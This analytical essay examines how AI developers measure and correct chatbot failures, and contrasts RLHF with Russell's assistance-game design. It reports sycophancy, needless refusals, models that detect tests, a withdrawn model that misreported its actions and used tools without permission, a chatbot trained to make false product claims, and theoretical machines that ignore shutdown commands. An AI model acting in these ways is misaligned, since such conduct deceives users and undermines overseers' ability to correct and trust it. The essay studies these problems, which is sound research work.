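Factual errors are the simplest case. Users sometimes flag a ChatGPT conversation because it contains a mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company removes identifying details from these conversations and gives them to new models. It then counts how often a new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better on both counts than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a good use of complaints, but it misses errors that users don't notice, such as a wrong answer that leads someone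 to believe her two medicines are safe together.

Emotional harm takes more work because people first have to agree on what it looks like. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) sets out five steps: define the possible harms, measure them, have outside experts check the definitions, change the model or the product, and measure again.

Emotional reliance on ChatGPT shows why the definition matters. Staff can't just search for people who enjoy talking to it, since millions do. OpenAI therefore wrote a detailed guide that separates ordinary use from an attachment that crowds out a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The guide also describes good and bad replies. If a user prefers talking to AI over real people, for example, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be friendly and explain that it can add to what people offer but not replace them. (The company's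 sample reply ends by asking what makes ChatGPT easier to talk to, which also keeps the conversation going.)

OpenAI uses these guides both to train the model and to track how well it does, so a mistake in a guide would make the training worse without showing up in the test results. The main protection against this is the outside experts. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, rated the model's answers or advised on the approach.

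### Users in crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and the same share had conversations that contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 percent is 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is 1.2 million. Some people belong to more than one group.

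Classifier errors can greatly distort estimates of such rare events. Suppose 300 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier finds 270 of them. If it also wrongly flags 430 of the other 999,700, an error rate of only 0.043 percent, it will flag 700 people in total. The estimate would then be 0.07 percent, although the true rate is 0.03 percent. A classifier that raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases would give the same estimate if the true rate were 0.14 percent. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases, and that its figures might change materially.

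The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Platformer pointed out that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who were ill before they started using it. But the number at risk could be larger than the estimates suggest. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5 to 15 percent of the population, are among the most vulnerable to constant validation. Most of them would show no sign of psychosis in any given week.

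In April 2025, ChatGPT praised a user who reported hearing radio signals through the walls. On October 3, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. In one of OpenAI's examples of the new behaviour, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT takes the fear seriously, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend.

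The table shows how much the update helped. A bad answer is one that did not fully meet OpenAI's guide. The first two columns compare the new version with the August version of GPT-5, but the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

| Subject | Bad answers in live traffic | Pass rate on OpenAI's automated test | Bad answers according to clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | −65% | 27% → 92% | −39% |
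| Suicide and self-harm | −65% | 77% → 91% | −52% |
| Emotional reliance | about −80% | 50% → 97% | −42% |

The figures from live use matter most to users, but OpenAI published them without the starting rates. A 65 percent reduction could mean a fall from 20 percent to 7 percent or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent.

The automated test exaggerates the improvement for a different reason. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). If two equally good models each failed one conversation in ten at random, the second would pass about nine-tenths of a test built from the first one's failures. Some of the rise from 27 to 92 percent probably came from this effect, though chance can hardly explain all of it.

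The clinicians found the smallest improvement, even though they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o. In August, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October update removed 65 percent of those that remained, the total fall since GPT-4o should have been at least 74 percent (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), but the clinicians found a fall of 39 percent. The figures can all be correct, because the clinicians judged conversations selected for difficulty, but the smaller figure is a better guide to the hardest cases.

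The clinicians agreed with each other on what makes a good answer 71 to 77 percent of the time, about as often as the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers. The 92 percent pass rate therefore measures how often the model followed OpenAI's guide, and some psychiatrists would have marked the same answers differently.

The update may have slightly reduced factual accuracy. On a set of short factual questions, the share of correct answers fell from 46 to 44 percent, and the share of invented answers rose from 49 to 52 percent.

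### What outsiders found

All of these measurements came from OpenAI or from clinicians working with it. The outside comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford's psychiatrists also favoured GPT-5 over GPT-4o.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported on a test by the MIT laboratory that had studied heavy users with OpenAI. GPT-5 had improved significantly at handling simulated mental health crises, but it still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. In OpenAI's own test, the October version scored 97 percent for emotional reliance. The results may differ because the tests used different versions of GPT-5, or because MIT asked about something that OpenAI's guide did not cover well. Addiction is an awkward subject for a company that wants people to return, because the best advice may be to use the product less.

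These outside tests support the direction of OpenAI's results but can't confirm the 65 percent figure. To check it, researchers would need a sample of real ChatGPT conversations from before and after the update, and the guide OpenAI used to judge them.

### Sycophancy after GPT-4o

By August 2025 OpenAI had a test for sycophancy, which its release process had lacked in April. The test used a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery, and lower scores were better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052, and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69 percent less common with the fast model among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

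This is substantial evidence that OpenAI's fix worked. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o rather than the unusually bad version it withdrew in April, which would have made the improvement look larger. The live figures also came from a random sample of answers, not only from conversations people had chosen to rate.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to lower a sycophancy score before reporting the model's sycophancy results. If the training and the test rewarded similar things, the model could have learned to avoid the flattery that OpenAI's scoring recognises while keeping subtler kinds. Adler had warned of this after the GPT-4o episode. An outside test that defined sycophancy differently would be a better check than a larger sample scored the same way.

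It is hard to tell how much further sycophancy has fallen since then. OpenAI warns that scores from its different system cards are generally not comparable, because it keeps changing its policies, test questions and graders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an automated audit in which an AI investigator probes each model in about 4,100 sessions and an AI judge scores the results on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The judge scores nearly every session for nearly every behaviour, relevant or not, so a model's average score for a fault depends on how many of the invented situations gave it a chance to show that fault. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models within the same audit.

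Neither kind of score can be compared with GPT-5's 0.052. Researchers can compare companies' models better by asking them all the same questions. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 2026 experiment with user profiles, for example, inappropriate agreement rose far less in Claude 4.6 Opus than in GPT-4o Mini. But GPT-4o Mini was an older, smaller model, and Meta, which ran the test, competes with both models' developers.

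Another problem is that newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, although the two performed similarly on most alignment tests. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that similar scores may therefore hide a decline. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave differently with a customer. This is another reason to measure live traffic, where people ask questions because they want an answer.

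### Long conversations

When people become dependent on a chatbot, or come to believe something false with its help, it usually happens over many messages, so tests of single answers can miss it almost completely.

In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 did worse in longer conversations than on single messages. Without the instructions that Anthropic normally adds for users of its Claude app, the model gave a safe answer to 99.3 percent of single messages that suggested a risk. It behaved appropriately throughout only 60 percent of the longer conversations, in which another AI played a user by following a script from Anthropic's experts. Five recent Claude models scored between 54 and 69 percent on this longer test, with margins of error of 9 to 14 points.

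Part of the drop is arithmetic. If each of a model's replies independently has a 99 percent chance of being safe, the chance that 50 in a row are all safe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. Two developers can therefore report very different numbers for the same behaviour. OpenAI reports the share of *messages* that are safe in its simulated conversations about mental health, so this model would score 99 percent. Anthropic reports the share of *conversations* that are appropriate from start to finish, so the same model would score about 61 percent if each conversation had 50 replies.

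The replies are not really independent, though. In tests on various subjects, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what a user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A determined or desperate user may therefore get an answer on the tenth attempt that the model refused to give on the first.

Fable 5.1's score on the long conversations rose from 60 to 94 percent with the usual instructions from Anthropic's app. That is a large gain from a few paragraphs of text, considering how little system prompts did to reduce GPT-4o's flattery. But the instructions protect only people who use that app. A company that builds a companion chatbot on the same model has to write its own instructions, although Anthropic also applies some other safeguards.

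Fixes can also weaken when a developer trains a new model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse at responding to some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the app's instructions had largely fixed the problem. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), noted some decline on safety measures in the November models. He was not worried, since most scores were still very high, and he suspected that the grading rules often marked the model down wrongly.

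In August 2025, OpenAI named long conversations as a weakness. Two months later, it reported that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by another 50 percent. A rate of 95 percent can't rise by half, so the two figures must come from different tests. OpenAI did not give the rate before the second improvement.

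The 2026 update also addressed danger that builds across separate conversations. For example, someone might describe a wish to die on Monday and ask a harmless-looking question about medicines on Thursday. A specially trained model now writes short factual notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. On the default model of the time, these changes improved safe responses by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for threats to other people. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as a warning sign.

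When OpenAI compared ordinary chats with and without the notes, users had no meaningful preference either way. The company presented this as reassurance that the notes did not make ChatGPT worse. It also means that users' choices in everyday chats would not have led OpenAI to this fix, and that training a model only on those choices would not have taught it the fix, even with more data.

### Needless refusals

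Users notice refusals much more easily than they notice flattery. A parent who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and gets a lecture about chemical weapons knows at once that the assistant has failed. If user complaints help developers find any kind of failure, they should help them find needless refusals.

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether a request seemed acceptable. With GPT-5, it switched to what it calls safe completions, a training method that evaluates the answer rather than the user's apparent motive. A parent can then learn which household products to keep apart without getting instructions for making a poison. OpenAI reported that answers became both safer and substantially more helpful. It later found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings.

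The table gives Anthropic's published rates for how its models handled two sets of messages, one harmful and the other harmless but on sensitive subjects. Both sets consisted of single messages in seven languages.

| Model and setting | Refused harmless requests | Gave no harmful help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 without app instructions | 0% | 94.67% |
| Opus 5 without app instructions | 0.09% | 96.34% |
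| Fable 5.1 in the Claude app | 0.34% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 in the Claude app | 0.47% | 98.54% |

Without the app's instructions, Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests, but it gave harmful help slightly more often than Opus 5. In one case it declined to give a dose for injecting a drug, then explained how to inject it more safely. Anthropic counted this as a failure, though many people who work with drug users would call it good advice. The app's instructions made the model safer but also led it to refuse about one in 300 harmless requests.

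It is unclear how much of this progress came from complaints. OpenAI said it adopted safe completions mainly because refusals work poorly when a user disguises a harmful purpose or when the same information can help or hurt. Customers' irritation may have made the work more urgent, but the published reasons are technical. Counting refusals also misses some of what annoys people, such as long warnings before an answer.

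### Faults that nobody was looking for

Users noticed HH's flattery so quickly that OpenAI decided to withdraw it two days after finishing the release. The fix for users in crisis came about seven months after the first emails to OpenAI's leaders in March 2025. The people in most danger weren't complaining, and OpenAI's investigators did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. They were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and material that exploited children.

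Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't prove that the chatbot caused each crisis, but a company that isn't looking for such harm will learn about it partly from users who have already been hurt.

In May 2025 OpenAI said that more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. The company had reason to examine this use sooner. Around 2020, Krueger, the policy researcher who had worried about Replika, tested OpenAI's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance.

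OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. It has also promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, and has reportedly done so at least once. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI scrapped a model due in October 2026 because it had been more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessors. The model had reportedly given false accounts of what it had done and used outside tools without permission.

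Business customers would have resented GPT-6.1 Astra's faults as much as OpenAI's testers did, so its cancellation is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would now hold back a model that users liked because it flattered them. OpenAI faced that decision in April 2025.

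## How the assistants differed from the design Russell had in mind

Russell expected value alignment from machines that stay unsure what their users want and keep learning it as they work. No developer has built a mass-market assistant that way, so a supporter of the hopeful prediction can argue that the record since 2020 does not test it. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, may be evidence against OpenAI's training method but not against the prediction.

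Russell's design has three principles: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from people's choices. RLHF loosely follows the third principle but drops the second.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized these ideas as what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world. The person knows her goal, at least in the sense that she acts as if she had one. The machine starts with only a probability for each goal she might have. Both get the same score, which depends only on her goal. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning therefore learns to get coffee for her, not for itself.

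Sharing a score gives the person a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, both players score

θ · (paperclips) + (1 − θ) · (staples)

Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot that took this as a clear preference for paperclips would make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less to her, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

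A ChatGPT user who clicks the thumbs-up has almost no such reason to teach, because the answer is already on the screen and the click, if it affects a later model at all, is combined with millions of other people's clicks.

### Why the machine asks, and when it stops deferring

Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to buy a non-refundable ticket for a user. She has a 70 percent chance of wanting it, in which case it would be worth 10 to her, and a 30 percent chance of not wanting it, in which case it would leave her 15 worse off. Buying it at once is worth 0.7 · 10 − 0.3 · 15 = 2.5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant proposes the purchase and she allows it only when she wants the ticket, the average is 0.7 · 10 = 7.

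*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved the general result. If the person always decides correctly, letting her stop the machine is never worse than having it act at once or shut itself down. It is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability both to helping her and to harming her. Such a machine has no reason to disable its off switch, because it is scored by how good the outcome is for her, and she would press the switch only when the action was bad for her. The machine can use the same calculation to decide when to ask her a question, which it should do when the likely improvement in its action outweighs the inconvenience to her.

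The result weakens when the person's behaviour is a poor guide to her goal. If she makes the wrong decision about the ticket in a fraction *e* of cases, whichever decision is right, proposing it is worth

7(1 − *e*) − 4.5*e* = 7 − 11.5*e*

This falls below 2.5 when *e* exceeds about 39 percent, and the assistant then does better by buying the ticket without asking. If it were 95 percent sure that she wanted the ticket, an error rate of just over 7 percent would be enough. The paper's own example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

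A machine can also be confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a machine may ignore a command to shut down if its list of possible goals leaves out the real one or its starting probabilities are mistaken. Designers can't fix this by making the machine unsure about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful. The loss is steeper when the machine has more actions to choose from, and a chatbot can choose among all possible replies.

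*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a case where even a sensible person can't correct the machine. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. The first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape, but the robot starts out 75 percent sure she wants the second. She puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes she is building as she would alone, it calculates that this move is twice as likely under the first shape. That raises the probability of the first shape from 25 percent to only 40 percent, so the robot finishes the wrong one. It would have done the same if she had put the block on top.

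The robot can resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the person chose her move partly to inform it. If she had wanted the second shape, she would have put the block on top, where nobody could misread it, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. But a user who types a hurried request into a chatbot may not have chosen her words that carefully.

### How RLHF differs

| | Assistance game | RLHF as assistants' makers have mostly used it |
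| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose goal counts | The person using the machine | Many judges, combined into one score |
| When the machine learns it | Throughout its use | Before release |
| What earns the score | How things turn out for the person | The rating of a single answer |
| What a question is worth | The improvement that the answer allows | Whatever rating the question gets |

In the 2022 essay, Russell described the main difference as the flow of information about preferences from people to machines at "run-time", while the machine is working. Chatbots have some of this, since a user who asks for shorter answers gets them, at least for a while. But the score used to train the chatbot is fixed by then, and it doesn't reward finding out what this user wants. Cursor retrains its model every few hours, which shortens the delay between use and training, but the programmers who use it still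 share one model.

The last row of the table matters most for everyday use. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and the likelier one is right 60 percent of the time. Raters give 1 to an answer with the right meaning, 0 to one with the wrong meaning and 0.3 to a question about which was meant. Guessing the likelier meaning earns 0.6 on average and asking earns 0.3, so training on single answers trains the model to guess. If raters instead scored the answer given after the user clarified, and deducted 0.1 for the user's time and patience, asking would earn 0.9 when that answer had the right meaning.

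Guessing can still be the better policy. If the user can correct a wrong guess, and doing so lowers the payoff by 0.2, guessing first earns 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.92. An assistant that rarely asks may therefore be serving its users well wherever they can see its mistakes, but not in the case of the two medicines, where the user won't correct the guess because she doesn't know it is wrong.

### Minecraft houses

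Until recently, the assistance game was mostly a theoretical proposal. To calculate the best behaviour, an assistant must plan for every goal the person might have and everything she might do next, and earlier experiments had involved fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, raised that number to more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

"AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games" tests assistants in the building game Minecraft. A person sees a blueprint of a house and starts to build it, while the assistant tries to help without seeing the blueprint. Each correct block adds a point to their shared score, and each wrong one subtracts a point. A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing because most of its early blocks were wrong. AssistanceZero, the paper's own algorithm, separates prediction from action. One part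 of its network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts the person's next move. A search through possible futures then uses both predictions to choose what to do.

The researchers compared it with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, a method similar to the training stage before RLHF. The first two columns below come from tests with a simulated builder, and the last comes from a study with real people.

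| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness rated by people (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full RLHF, because people can't easily judge whether a single step left or right was helpful. Their results therefore don't show that RLHF would have done worse.

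I would put more weight on the fact that every builder in the study had a blueprint and knew exactly what the finished house should look like. The researchers could therefore count the wrong blocks. Someone who asks an assistant whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant has no blueprint, and he needs help partly to work out what he wants.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, gave the first provably efficient methods for a person and an assistant who play the same game repeatedly. Over many rounds, the pair's average score approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best joint strategy would have scored. The researchers also proved that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

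### Assistants that ask

Other researchers have kept the chatbot and changed what its training rewards. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scored each reply by what happened afterwards, using a second model to play the user for a few more turns. The score combined success at the task, a penalty for length and another model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. A clarifying question could therefore score well if it improved the rest of the conversation enough to outweigh the length it added.

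In a test of CollabLLM, 201 people each wrote a document with an assistant. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time spent by 10.4 percent compared with the model it was built from. One person who got the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and the participants graded their own documents, but people who have just spent half an hour on a document know a good deal about whether the help was useful.

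On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM responded with a clarifying question to 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4o. It did the same for 28 percent of the clear ones, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4o. At those rates, CollabLLM would make the right choice between clarifying and answering more often than GPT-4o only if more than 38 percent of users' questions were ambiguous. A lower share would be enough if a wrong guess did more harm than a needless question, as it would with the medicines.

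The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Russell's design. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much better it could act with that answer, and asks only if the gain outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, this method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. The method led to fewer questions when users could easily correct a bad answer.

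In the same study, ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when they had more time to reason. The extra effort seemed to go into the answer. More capable models may therefore not start asking for clarification on their own if nothing in their training rewards it.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method only on simulated users, and much of this research also uses simulated users for training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an assistant trained with a role-playing model may learn to handle a narrow range of conversations and then fail with real people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) took the reward from the simulated user instead of a separate judge, and small assistants trained this way met more of the requirements on task checklists. This is progress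 on tasks with a checklist, but in personal advice, an assistant could learn the same faults from pleasing a simulated user as from pleasing a real one.

### Ratings after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed when the chatbot is rated. Their main test was set in an online shop, where a customer might need a television with 8K resolution and only the chatbot can see which models have it. They trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation had shown whether the purchase met the customer's need. A language model supplied both sets of ratings.

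The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to say that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Training did not reward the other chatbot for this, because a false claim can raise a customer's expectations without changing what the simulated television does when it arrives. Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots with 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
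| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows a risk of choosing models by A/B test. The chatbots' immediate ratings differed by 0.05, which could easily be due to chance with about 100 people for each chatbot. A company that looked only at these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest version, although the other one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

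This is the best evidence so far for asking for feedback later, though the shop was an easy case. The researchers told each customer what to look for, and a simulation can check a screen's resolution but not whether someone was right to leave a marriage. The method also leaves the other differences from an assistance game in place. It still trains one model for everybody, and the model doesn't stay unsure what the person using it wants.

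### Memory, and robots at home

Memory is the feature of today's products that comes closest to learning one person's values. An assistant that stores facts about a user and draws on earlier conversations can give a vegetarian suitable recipes without asking about their diet again. In the TED talk, Russell used "values" broadly enough to include preferences about pizza, and in that sense this is value learning.

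However, a stored note mostly records what someone said or seemed to like, which an assistance game treats only as evidence of what the person actually wants. Suppose the man with the savings talks about the restaurant every evening for a month. The memory may record that he is excited about it and likes encouragement. Both are true, but neither settles how much he would mind losing the money, or whether he would rather have heard the objections in March. Models agreed inappropriately more often when given a short profile, which suggests that they use such notes partly to predict what a person would like to hear.

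People's values also change, and Russell asked whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of them. An assistant that remembers someone as anxious and keeps reassuring him could change him without anyone intending it, much as Russell feared that recommendation algorithms change their users.

Home robots, the subject of Russell's story about the cat, have added little evidence so far. Owners mostly give robot vacuum cleaners their preferences through settings, such as a cleaning schedule or a room to avoid, so they have to think of each preference first. It is unclear whether the more general robots now being developed for homes infer anything their owners haven't told them. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulated kitchen, even the best method missed about four preferences in ten.

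### Would the design have saved the prediction?

The defence of Russell is fair for the early years. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, nobody knew how to solve an assistance game of any realistic size, while RLHF worked on whatever customers typed. That the first chatbots didn't use Russell's design is therefore weak evidence that the market rejected it.

Companies now have more commercial reason to adopt some parts of Russell's design than others. People who used CollabLLM finished sooner and liked it better, which gives companies a reason to build assistants that ask good questions. Feedback collected after users have seen the consequences is harder to sell. A shop that has to take back unwanted televisions would gain from the honest chatbot, but a company that only gives advice has no returns to avoid, and users' immediate ratings were the same whether or not the chatbot was honest.

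Better incentives also wouldn't settle how far a machine should trust a person's behaviour as evidence of his goals. If everything the Toronto recruiter typed indicated that he wanted to pursue his formula, a machine that treated his behaviour as a reliable guide would have become steadily more confident that it should help. One that treated him as unreliable would have had grounds to overrule him, as the car overrules the toddler, but few adults would accept that from a product. The mathematics can't determine which assumption to use without an account of how people go wrong, which Russell listed among the open research problems. The guides that OpenAI wrote with clinicians are a rough, hand-written version of such an account for a few kinds of crisis.

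This defence therefore works better for the design, which nobody has tried at scale, than for the prediction. If learning what people value requires a different kind of machine, companies have to want to build it, even where customers can't tell the difference. In 2022 Russell himself treated adoption as a separate problem that would remain even if researchers solved all the others.
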